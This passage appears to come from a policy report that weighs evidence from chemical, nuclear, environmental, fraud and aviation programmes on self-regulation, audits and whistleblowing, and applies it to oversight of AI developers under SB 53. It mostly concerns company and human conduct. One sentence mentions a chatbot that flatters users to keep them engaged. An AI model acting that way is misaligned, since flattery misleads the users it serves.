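The same two economists found nearly the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. When they instead matched member plants with non-member plants that had similar recorded characteristics, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15 percent from the same starting rate. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

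The same programme may have done better on accidents because accidents harm the company that has them. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its workers and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly affect neighbours who may never notice. So companies had their own reasons to follow the safety codes and learn from their rivals' mistakes.

If AI companies respond to similar incentives, they will probably cooperate sooner on failures that would embarrass all of them, such as a model helping someone carry out a terrorist attack. They have much less reason to change a feed that angers users or a chatbot that flatters users, as long as those users keep coming back.

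### After the auditors arrived

The industry responded to criticism. The Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at the university where Lenox taught, reported the pollution findings in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). An industry representative replied that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had played a direct role in improving the programme.

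The main improvement was compulsory certification by outside auditors. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013), a draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, reports that independent firms began auditing members' headquarters and plants in 2005. Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

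In the finished study, published under nearly the same title, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used records from 821 plants for 1996 to 2010 to compare changes in emissions at member plants after certification began with changes at other chemical plants over the same years. They found that certification had no statistically detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect either.

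One likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems and did not limit emissions. They checked whether a company had a process for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, so a company with modest goals could pass. Certification also had less to add by 2002, when laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the activities that Responsible Care required, up from 13 percent in 1988.

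Despite these results, outside audits may sometimes work. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also certifies systems rather than emissions. A draft by Vidovic and colleagues describes the two most systematic studies of it, which both found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones.

Responsible Care's members also had to publish environmental information on the association's website. This gave outsiders more information, although certification had not made the plants measurably cleaner.

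An AI auditor could make the same mistake by certifying that a developer has a safety committee, a written testing procedure and a log of decisions. The certificate would not show whether one week of testing was enough to find a dangerous capability. To learn that, the auditor would have to examine the test results and repeat some of the tests.

### Companies that report their own violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried to get companies to look for their own violations. Under its 1995 Audit Policy, the EPA reduces or waives the fine if a company finds a violation, reports it promptly, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another. The agency also gives a loose assurance that it won't refer the case for criminal prosecution. The offer excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported themselves between 1997 and 2003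 (Toffel and Short, 2007, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*). Some had shipped hazardous waste to unauthorised sites, while others had failed to file a report or attach a label.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, explain why a company might prefer not to audit itself. An internal audit may prompt a disgruntled employee to blow the whistle, and even loyal employees may have to testify about what it found. Audit records may also reach the EPA in "unmarked brown envelopes". Relying on insiders for transparency can therefore discourage companies from looking for problems. An AI developer that fears a leak has a reason not to run a dangerous-capability test unless a law or a precise public promise requires it.

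*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) reports that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better. Regulators also shifted inspections away from these companies, and inspectors who visit less often will find fewer violations even if nothing has changed. But the companies' environmental performance improved too, so fewer inspections probably do not explain the whole result. In an earlier version of the study, a 2008 working paper, Toffel and Short measured environmental performance by counting abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They found strong evidence of a decline at facilities with clean past records and none at facilities with worse ones.

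Selection matters less here if the EPA is only deciding where to send inspectors. Suppose only careful companies report themselves. The EPA can then safely inspect them less often, even if the policy hasn't changed anyone's conduct. But it can't conclude that a careless company would reform if persuaded to sign up.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which kept their commitments to police themselves. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do so. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions.

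The last two findings are compatible, because a company can be inspected often without being ordered to make a promise. A company that signs up under direct threat may do only the minimum needed to remove the threat. Companies that volunteer may also have been more conscientious to begin with, so it does not follow that regulators should stop making threats. For AI, the findings support inspecting every developer regularly over demanding pledges once.

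The Audit Policy mainly improved what the government knew. A similar policy for AI developers might let a company that had cut a promised four-week test to one week admit it, finish the test and pay a smaller fine. SB 53's fines are too low for a discount to tempt a large developer, so the policy would need higher penalties.

### The nuclear industry's private inspectors

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States is a member. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies inspects each plant, and INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The industry's chief executives learn how one another's plants performed, which puts peer pressure on those whose plants are badly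 run. The utilities' mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

The public does not see the ratings or the inspection reports. INPO has given some reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, on condition that it keep them confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold them from a campaign group. Defenders of this secrecy usually argue that plant staff speak more frankly about mistakes when their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

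In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which King and Lenox cite, Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the two decades after INPO's founding. Drawing on Rees, King and Lenox identify three differences between INPO's situation and Responsible Care's: the nuclear industry had fewer companies, government regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish any company that ignored INPO. INPO twice chose to reveal its assessment to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

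It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and there is no group of non-members for comparison. In their draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that the lack of a comparison group is common in concentrated industries, where almost every company joins a programme at the same time. The case for INPO therefore rests on Rees's detailed history and the plausibility of INPO's methods, and the statistical evidence is weaker than for the chemical industry. Still, INPO had inspections, financial consequences and a regulator that could close a plant, and early Responsible Care had none of these in its own design.

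### Would the same methods work for AI?

INPO's inspections would be hard to copy directly in AI. When INPO began, most utilities had local monopolies, so a visiting engineer could learn little of competitive value. An engineer who spent two weeks with a rival AI company's testing team could learn highly valuable secrets. King and Lenox propose sanctions administered by "informed outsiders", which would suit AI better. Boeing's employees certified parts of their own company's aircraft for the regulator, so they were informed but not outsiders. SB 53's sponsors dropped independent audits from the bill, so AI developers in California mostly assess themselves, as chemical companies did in the 1990s.

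Inspectors would also need comparable data. Researchers could judge Responsible Care because factories reported the same chemicals, in pounds, to the same public database. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is currently one of them, because two developers can test for the same danger with different questions, amounts of effort and thresholds. A law that required each large developer to run a few common tests and publish the results might do more for transparency than another code of conduct.

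An AI industry body would struggle to punish its members. Competition law often restricts the penalties a trade association can impose, and expelling a company achieves little if it can keep selling its models. Insurance premiums might work better if developers needed the cover, but insurers have little history of AI accidents on which to base prices. Without strong sanctions, the industry body would have good reason to investigate its members lightly, as in DeMarzo and colleagues' model.

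The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor, but California's Attorney General can only seek fines under SB 53. The European Commission is better placed than California to back up self-regulation, because the AI Act lets it restrict general-purpose models or withdraw them from the market. That threat is credible only if the Commission has the technical staff to recognise a dangerous model.

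Nuclear companies also had strong reasons to care about one another's safety. Another serious accident could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, and utilities couldn't move their reactors abroad. A disaster caused by one AI model would probably bring strict rules for all developers, so they share some interest in preventing it. A smaller scandal, however, may help a company's rivals, because customers can switch to another chatbot in minutes. Self-regulation in AI is therefore more promising for catastrophic risks than for everyday harms, much as Responsible Care seems to have done more about accidents than about pollution.

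Even if an AI version of INPO improved safety, the public would learn almost nothing from its confidential ratings. Secrecy is easier to accept for reactors because the NRC conducts its own inspections and publishes many of the results. An AI body could publish each developer's rating and the standard behind it, give the full report to a regulator, and withhold from the public only details that would help criminals or expose legitimate trade secrets. Some developers might then be less frank with inspectors, but the regulator and some of each developer's employees would have the full report. If a company told investors that its testing was excellent after inspectors had found it inadequate, any of those employees could report a documented discrepancy.

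## What records from other industries show about whistleblowing

The best records of what happens after employees report their companies come from fraud cases. Fraud leads to lawsuits, settlements and fines, which researchers can count, and in the United States the person who exposed it may collect part of the money. Less is recorded about safety complaints, although they are closer to what an AI engineer would report.

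### Who uncovers fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to identify who first exposed each large American corporate fraud between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, because lawyers sue almost automatically when a big company's share price falls sharply on bad news. They kept companies with at least $750 million in assets and dropped suits that a court dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. The remaining 216 cases are strictly allegations, since such suits settle before a verdict.

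The researchers then searched about 800 news articles per case to find who had started the story. The famous insider was not always first. They credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, although the press called Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, the whistleblower.

Employees exposed 17 percent of the 152 frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 percent, journalists and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors about 10 percent, and the SEC, the securities regulator, 7 percent. Employees may deserve more credit than this, because they may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists.

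Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, against 14 percent in all other industries. Healthcare companies bill the government, so their employees can use the False Claims Act, which pays whistleblowers part of what the government recovers. Dyck and colleagues conclude that this reward explains the difference. Healthcare had proportionally fewer frivolous suits, so rewards did not seem to attract weak cases. They also checked other explanations. Employees in regulated industries as a whole were no more likely to expose fraud. Companies with fewer layers of management did have more employee whistleblowers, but this did not account for the gap.

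The gap depends on very few cases, though, since the percentages imply about 17 healthcare frauds, seven of them exposed by employees. A share of detected cases can also mislead. Suppose two industries each commit 100 frauds, and employees expose 10 in each. If journalists, auditors and regulators expose another 60 in the first industry but only 14 in the second, employees account for 14 percent of detected frauds in the first and 42 percent in the second. Employees are equally willing to speak in both industries, but outside scrutiny is weaker in the second.

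In this example, 30 frauds remain undetected in the first industry and 76 in the second, and nobody could tell that from the detected cases. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe frauds that nobody caught, or those that a company stopped before the public heard of them. Employees may expose more frauds than any other group and still not report most of the fraud they see.

Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect. But the share of frauds detected by auditors rose from 6 to 24 percent after a new standard that year gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The records end in 2004, so they cover only a short period after the Act passed.

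### Bigger rewards, more lawsuits

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, when suppliers were cheating the Union Army, and greatly strengthened it in 1986. The act lets a whistleblower sue a company on the government's behalf. The court keeps the suit secret, typically for about two years, while the Department of Justice investigates and decides whether to join. A losing company can owe three times the amount of the false claims. The whistleblower gets 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government joins and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't. A good case can go ahead even when officials are too busy to take it up.

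*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined 5,138 of these suits from 1994 to 2012 to test whether larger rewards produce more reports. During that time, rulings by three federal appeals courts raised the likely payout in their regions. In 2002, for example, one court decided that damages could exceed the amount in the original complaint. Because the rulings came in different years and covered only some courts, the researchers could compare courts where rewards had risen with courts where they had not. This is much better evidence than a comparison of healthcare with other industries.

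Courts in the affected regions received 6.9 percent more suits, and the number elsewhere did not fall, so whistleblowers were not simply moving their cases. The Department of Justice spent 36.5 percent longer investigating each suit. The share of suits that the government joined and the share that companies settled each rose by about 3 percent. These results count against the common objection that rewards mainly attract meritless suits. Employees were also no less likely to have complained inside the company first, contrary to the other common worry about rewards. Even so, fewer than 30 percent of all suits over the whole period ended in a settlement.

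The court papers also contain the whistleblowers' accounts of how their employers responded. Most companies ignored the complaint, 10 percent tried to cover the problem up, and only 6 percent opened an internal investigation. But an employee whose company fixed the problem had little reason to sue, so these figures provide almost no evidence of how internal channels usually work.

About four fifths of the employees reported some retaliation, and more than a third said the company had fired them. This is close to what Dyck and colleagues found among 17 named employees. Dey and colleagues used public records to track as many as 1,168 whistleblowers for up to ten years, and compared them with coworkers of the same sex, similar age and similar jobs. The whistleblowers' incomes were about $5,500 to $6,500 a year lower. The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, so Dey and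 colleagues consider the consequences less severe than earlier research suggested.

That conclusion is too optimistic for AI companies. The researchers had no pay records, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. By that measure, an engineer who lost $2 million in shares but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. A reward of $140,000 is nearly three years' pay for a typical American employee, but only about a quarter of one year's median pay for an engineer at Anthropic.

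### What one exposed fraud can prevent

A successful report may also frighten other companies into stopping their own misconduct. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) measured this effect in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for Americans who are over 65 or disabled.

Leder-Luis studied four groups of successful False Claims Act cases, covering dozens of lawsuits against hundreds of healthcare providers. The cases concerned outlier payments (extra money for unusually expensive patients), Botox, a spinal procedure called kyphoplasty, and unnecessary hospital admissions. For each group, Leder-Luis built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other kinds of care that no such lawsuit had affected and whose costs had followed the same path beforehand. Suppose spending on a suspicious treatment and on its control are both $100 million a month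 before a lawsuit. If spending on the treatment then drops to $40 million while the control rises to $110 million, the estimated saving for that month is $70 million, less any increase in spending on substitute treatments.

Medicare saved an estimated $18.9 billion this way over the first five years after the suits, compared with $1.9 billion from the settlements. The government spent less than $108.5 million handling all False Claims Act whistleblower suits in 2018. In the kyphoplasty case, Leder-Luis found no evidence that the change in care harmed patients.

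A typical suit surely prevents much less than these did, because the study chose from the largest successful ones. The study also doesn't estimate what would have happened without a whistleblower law. Government investigators might eventually have caught some of the same frauds. Still, the study is good evidence that one insider's report can change the conduct of companies the insider never worked for.

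Leder-Luis could measure deterrence because Medicare keeps a record of every bill it pays. No comparable record exists for AI. If an engineer exposed a one-week safety test that should have lasted four weeks, rival developers might lengthen their own tests, but outsiders couldn't tell. Requiring every large developer to report the hours it spent on each dangerous-capability test would make this kind of research possible.

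### Making dismissal cheaper

Money can also encourage reporting by reducing what an employee stands to lose. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make dismissal less costly without changing how dangerous a workplace is. After the increases, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which found more violations and imposed larger total penalties, so the extra complaints were not baseless. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

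An abstract of the same research, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law completely preventing whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9 percent. This figure is an extrapolation, because unemployment benefits replace only part of a wage, and only temporarily.

These workers reported hazards with no offer of a share of a fine, and in that respect they resemble AI safety staff more than the healthcare employees do. But unemployment benefits of a few hundred dollars a week would mean little to an engineer with $2 million in unvested shares.

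### A quiet hotline

Companies' own hotlines also produce records. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which provides reporting systems to over half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. According to a summary by the anti-corruption research centre U4, companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less for them.

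A company can have more internal reports and less misconduct than another, because the number of reports also depends on how willing employees are to report. Suppose 100 breaches occur at one company and employees report 10 percent of them, or 10. At another company, 40 breaches occur and employees report half, or 20. The second company has twice as many reports and less than half as many breaches. It also learns of 20 problems while they may still be cheap to fix. In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch (2018) compare such a company to a family whose teenager brings problems to the dinner table.

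Many executives nevertheless told the researchers that their goal was to have no reports. In an article about the research, NAVEX Global (2018) points out that a company can easily achieve this by not telling employees about the hotline or by making them uncomfortable using it. The article also cites a survey in which nearly 30 percent of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

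The finding is a correlation, and NAVEX sells hotlines. Companies with busy hotlines were also older and more profitable, and good management might lead to both a busy hotline and few lawsuits without one causing the other. An increase in reports can also be a bad sign. If the number triples at a company whose staff and hotline have not changed, something has probably gone wrong. A board can learn more by also checking how many reports investigators confirm, how long investigations take, and how many employees say in an anonymous survey that they saw a problem and did not report it.

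Directors of large AI developers in California will need to read such numbers carefully in their quarterly reports under SB 53. A quarter in which no one raises a concern could mean that testing went well, or that the safety staff don't trust the channel or don't know they are allowed to use it.

### How the SEC pays for information

In the SEC's programme, the whistleblower supplies information and the commission brings the case. To qualify for an award, a person must volunteer original information before the SEC or another listed authority asks about the matter, and the information must lead to a successful action with sanctions of more than $1 million. The award is 10 to 30 percent of the money the commission collects. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes one whistleblower who saved the commission's staff a great deal of time and won an award, but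 received no payment with the final order because the wrongdoer had not yet paid anything.

The percentage depends on how important the information was and how much the whistleblower helped afterwards. The SEC can raise it if the whistleblower also reported inside the company, and lower it if they delayed or took part in the misconduct. In fiscal 2025 it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement. Since late 2020 it has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30 percent if that comes to no more than $5 million and nothing counts against them. The money comes from a fund financed by sanctions on wrongdoers.

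Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* reports that the programme paid more than $1.1 billion to 214 people in its first ten years, and that their information helped the commission collect almost $5 billion. These totals do not prove that the programme deters anyone. The yearly amounts have since varied widely.

| Fiscal year (ends 30 September) | People rewarded | Total awards | Average per person |
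|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) records about 24,980 whistleblower tips that year, and the commission received about 27,000 the next. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips and about 12,000 of the 2025 tips. The commission made fewer than one award for every 500 tips it received, though without those two people the 2024 figure is closer to one for every 230. Neither figure measures an insider's chance of success, because most awards go to people who sent their tips years earlier, and one fraud may produce many tips. In fiscal 2025 the commission denied awards to 275 people, nearly six for every person it rewarded, but some of those denied had claimed money from cases in which the staff never used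 their information.

The programme has come under strain. Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm, reports that the SEC lost 17 percent of its staff in fiscal 2025. *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* (Whistleblower Network News) reports that the commission then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. In August, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) reported only a marginal increase in total payouts. Payouts for the year still reached the $158 million shown in the table (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*), so the commission apparently approved several large awards in the last weeks. Smoak, whose law firm represents whistleblowers, thinks the SEC has become stingier with awards but still strongly supports the programme.

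Future whistleblower awards may be smaller. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that SEC enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026 and the money ordered in them fell to about $1.1 billion. An award is a share of the money ordered in a case and usually comes years after the tip, so weak enforcement now means less to share later. The commission's leaders say they don't measure success by how many cases they bring, and they are encouraging staff to open cases that fit their stated priorities. The SEC might not act on an accurate tip about misleading AI safety claims if the tip falls outside those priorities.

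A slow or stingy programme may also receive fewer good tips. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees often haven't heard of regulators' whistleblower programmes or doubt that anyone will investigate. Regulators increasingly issue press releases to persuade them otherwise. Several months of denials would tend to confirm employees' doubts.

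### Pilots who report to NASA

American pilots have had a very different reporting channel since 1976. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

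The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which does aviation research but cannot punish pilots, took over the reports. The scheme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

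A pilot fills in a form describing an incident. NASA's analysts read it, call the pilot if they need more detail, then cut off the strip with the pilot's name and mail it back as proof that the pilot filed a report. They put a version without names in a public database, discuss instructive incidents in a monthly newsletter, and alert people who can fix urgent hazards.

The pilot gets limited immunity in return. The FAA may not use the report to punish the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation but will waive the fine or suspension. The waiver applies only if the pilot broke the rule inadvertently, reported it within ten days and has had no other violation in the past five years.

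Reporting is voluntary, so the database cannot show how often a mistake happens. It is also hard to say how many crashes the system has prevented. But pilots have kept using it for half a century without a cash reward, and they can report a confusing chart or a near miss without accusing anyone of an offence.

AI developers could use something similar for honest mistakes. Suppose an evaluator finds that a bug in a widely used test made a model look unable to help with a biological weapon when it could. Rival companies may be relying on the same test, and a neutral body could warn all of them without naming the company that found the bug.

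This would not solve the San Francisco engineer's problem. Her managers cut the test on purpose, and the pilots' immunity excludes deliberate violations. The system also protects pilots from the regulator, but she mainly fears her employer. Removing names works much better among hundreds of thousands of pilots than among a handful of frontier developers, where describing an unusual test might identify the company.

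### When there is no fine to share

The False Claims Act and the SEC's programme both require an offence and a large sum of money, but AI safety concerns often involve neither. SB 53 caps the penalty for a violation at $1 million, so a single violation could never meet a threshold like the SEC's, which requires more than $1 million.

Government contracts could supply the missing money in some cases. Suppose a federal agency buys the engineer's model under a contract that requires four weeks of safety testing, and the company bills the agency knowing it tested for only one. She might then have a False Claims Act case, though she would have to show that the testing mattered to the agency's decision to pay. If a court put the government's loss at $20 million and tripled it, the smallest share, 15 percent, would be $9 million. That is more than the $4.75 million she would need to break even with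 a one-in-five chance of collecting. Agencies could create this incentive without a new law by writing precise testing requirements into their contracts, but only for the models they buy.

Workplace safety law offers a better model for dangers that break no specific rule. American employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. A worker can report a serious danger as a violation even if no rule covers the particular machine involved. A similar duty for AI developers would give engineers a violation to report when a safety framework is vague about testing or doesn't cover it. Companies would argue about which hazards count as "recognised", but a developer could hardly deny recognising the risk of biological weapons if its own safety framework lists it.

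## What whistleblowers and employees say

Court files and hotline logs begin when somebody makes a formal report, so they contain little about why the person came forward or whom they had already told. To find out, researchers have interviewed whistleblowers, read an advice line's notes on its callers, and collected the stories of whistleblowers who became well known.

Beri and Baker used published accounts of 30 cases, drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing and the person's reports of it. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. A typical whistleblower in the sample was a well-educated man in his mid-forties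 at an organisation with more than 10,000 employees.

Many results are ranges because the sources often leave a question open. At least 17 of the 30 people suffered retaliation, and the evidence was unclear for three more, so the rate is between 57 and 67 percent. That range accounts only for the missing information. With 30 cases, sampling error adds about 17 points either way, so the true rate among listed whistleblowers could plausibly be from about 40 to 84 percent.

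A bigger problem is that the lists contain only famous people whose reports had some effect. They leave out an engineer whose manager fixes a problem after one conversation, or one whose employer quietly dismisses her and carries on. Only four of the 30 (13 percent) sought anonymity, among them the source of the Panama Papers. Beri and Baker attribute this partly to their sampling, since a story with a named hero is more likely to become well known.

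### Why people report

Beri and Baker found a moral motive in 26 of 30 cases and could not tell in the other four. They compared several accounts of each case to guard against flattering self-descriptions. But this finding doesn't explain why these people spoke up and others didn't, because their silent colleagues may have had the same values. Money seems to have been part of the motive in eight cases. That number would probably have been higher if rewards had been more widely available, since only four of the 30 people used a legal procedure that could have paid them one.

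For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello interviewed 26 of the 42 whistleblowers they had identified behind 17 False Claims Act cases that drug companies settled between 2001 and 2009. All 26 were eligible for rewards and received a median of $3 million, but all said the reward had not motivated them to join the lawsuit. Eleven cited integrity, seven justice, and seven altruism or public safety. Five said they wanted to protect themselves because they feared being blamed if someone else discovered the fraud.

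These answers seem to conflict with the finding by Dey and colleagues that higher payouts led to more lawsuits. People may have been embarrassed to mention money. But rewards could increase reporting even if whistleblowers are telling the truth about their motives, because a lawyer who expects a share of the reward has a reason to suggest a lawsuit to a client who had never considered one. Only six of the 26 had set out to use the False Claims Act. Others went to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or sued because family or friends encouraged them.

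Sixteen of the 22 insiders Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed noticed the problem after joining the company or moving to a new position. A new member of an AI testing team might likewise question a one-week safety test that her colleagues had come to accept.

### From the line manager to the regulator

Eighteen of those 22 insiders first tried to fix the problem inside the company. One of them took his concerns from his head of department up to the chief executive. Managers told 12 of the insiders to follow orders and assured four that the conduct was legal.

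The most detailed record of the whistleblowing process comes from Protect (formerly Public Concern at Work), a British charity that gives workers free advice. In *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017) coded the charity's notes on 1,000 people who phoned between August 2009 and December 2010. Of these, 868 had already raised a concern at least once.

| Attempt | People | Inside the organisation | Outside it | Through a union |
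|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 868 | 89.6% | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| Second | 484 | 72.3% | 23.8% | 3.9% |
| Third | 142 | 59.9% | 35.9% | 4.2% |
| Fourth | 22 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 4.5% |

About half the callers started with their line manager. Those who tried a second time most often went to someone higher in management. Vandekerckhove and Phillips suggest that people look for a more independent listener each time, inside or outside the organisation. They also cite interviews with more than 200 American whistleblowers, many of whom had taken on the role almost by accident. These people expected a manager to correct the problem, and became more determined when the manager tried to discredit or punish them.

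Beri and Baker also found that whistleblowers moved from internal to outside reporting, but in very different proportions. Only half of their whistleblowers reported internally first, and at least 83 percent made their final report to an outsider. On the advice line, only about 18 percent of callers had gone to a regulator or another outside body on their last recorded attempt. Both groups are unusual. Beri and Baker's famous whistleblowers are known because their stories became public, while some callers were still in the middle of a dispute, and the notes end when a person stops calling. Vandekerckhove and Phillips also cite a study of Australian public servants in which 97 percent of whistleblowing began internally and 90 percent stayed internal. A government office for AI whistleblowers should therefore expect to hear about only a small share of concerns, mostly after a company has mishandled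 them.

Callers thought outsiders responded better. Of those who first reported to a line manager, 11 percent said that the wrongdoing had stopped or that they had high hopes for an investigation, compared with 53 percent of those who first went to a regulator. But the second figure is based on only 19 callers, none of whom said the wrongdoing had stopped. People with stronger evidence may also be more willing to approach a regulator.

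Anonymous channels protect employees less because people usually raise their concerns openly first. By the time someone uses a confidential hotline, at least one manager often knows who has been complaining. Some of the drug-company whistleblowers were obvious suspects because they had already complained internally, even though the court kept their lawsuits secret. If the San Francisco engineer objects to the one-week test in a meeting and then uses the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires, her managers will probably guess who sent the report. Early advice could help her avoid this, but only 5 percent of the British callers sought advice before raising their concern with anyone.

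AI safety staff may also find it hard to tell when they have become whistleblowers, because reporting worrying results is part of their job. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, warn that a company could argue that an evaluator who reported such results was only doing her job and so was not protected as a whistleblower. They recommend that AI whistleblower laws explicitly cover warnings employees give as part of their normal duties.

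### What reporting costs

Employers dismissed 20 to 30 percent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, and 13 to 23 percent received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent but helped the careers of 17 to 30 percent. The share whose careers benefited is probably higher among famous whistleblowers.

Eighteen of the 22 drug-company insiders said their employer had pressured them. At least eight suffered severe financial harm, and only two still worked in the industry after the settlement. The cases lasted almost five years on average, and 13 of the 26 people interviewed reported stress-related health problems. One advised others to "try to find another job or just shut your mouth". Even so, 22 of the 26 felt they had done something important.

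Drug and Device Law, a blog by lawyers who defend drug companies, criticized the study in *New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010) because its sample included no prosecutors, no manufacturers and "not even an unsuccessful whistleblower". The point about manufacturers is fair, since they might have disputed some of the stories. But people whose cases failed would probably have described a worse experience, because they had no settlement to make up for lost pay. Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledge this.

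The advice-line notes record how management treated 331 of the 868 callers after their first report, and 93 percent of those 331 described retaliation. The rate for all callers would be 35 percent if none of the others suffered retaliation and 97 percent if all of them did. Because so much information is missing, the range given by Beri and Baker's method would be too wide to be of much use.

### How many people stay silent

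Workplace surveys reach people who saw wrongdoing and told nobody. The largest recent one is the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023), which questioned 75,495 employees through online panels. The same organisation announced separate American results in *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey® U.S. Trends Report* (2025). The Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024) covers 16 countries. Kemp's *Most Unethical Behavior Goes Unreported and Unresolved*, written for the polling company Gallup, describes a nationally representative American survey from May 2024.

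| Survey | Employees | Knew of misconduct in the past year | Of those, reported it | Of those who reported, suffered retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 42 countries (median country) | 75,495 | 65% | 72% | 46% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, United States | More than 2,800 | 46% | 64% | 49% |
| Institute of Business Ethics, 16 countries | 12,000 | 25% | 64% | 46% |
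| Gallup (Kemp), United States | 21,543 | 23% | 43% | No figure |

The results depend heavily on the questions. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative asks about 26 specific kinds of misconduct, while Gallup asks about first-hand knowledge of "unethical behavior". A detailed list probably reminds people of incidents they would otherwise forget or dismiss as minor. Out of every 100 American employees, 29 reported misconduct according to the initiative (64 percent of 46) and 10 according to Gallup (43 percent of 23). Neither number is a sound basis for predicting how many reports an AI company will receive.

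Changes within one survey are more informative. In the initiative's American results, the share of witnesses who reported what they saw fell from 75 percent in 2017 to 71 percent in 2020 and 64 percent in 2023. Nearly half of those who reported said they had suffered retaliation, a figure roughly consistent across the surveys. These are employees' own perceptions, and some managers would surely disagree.

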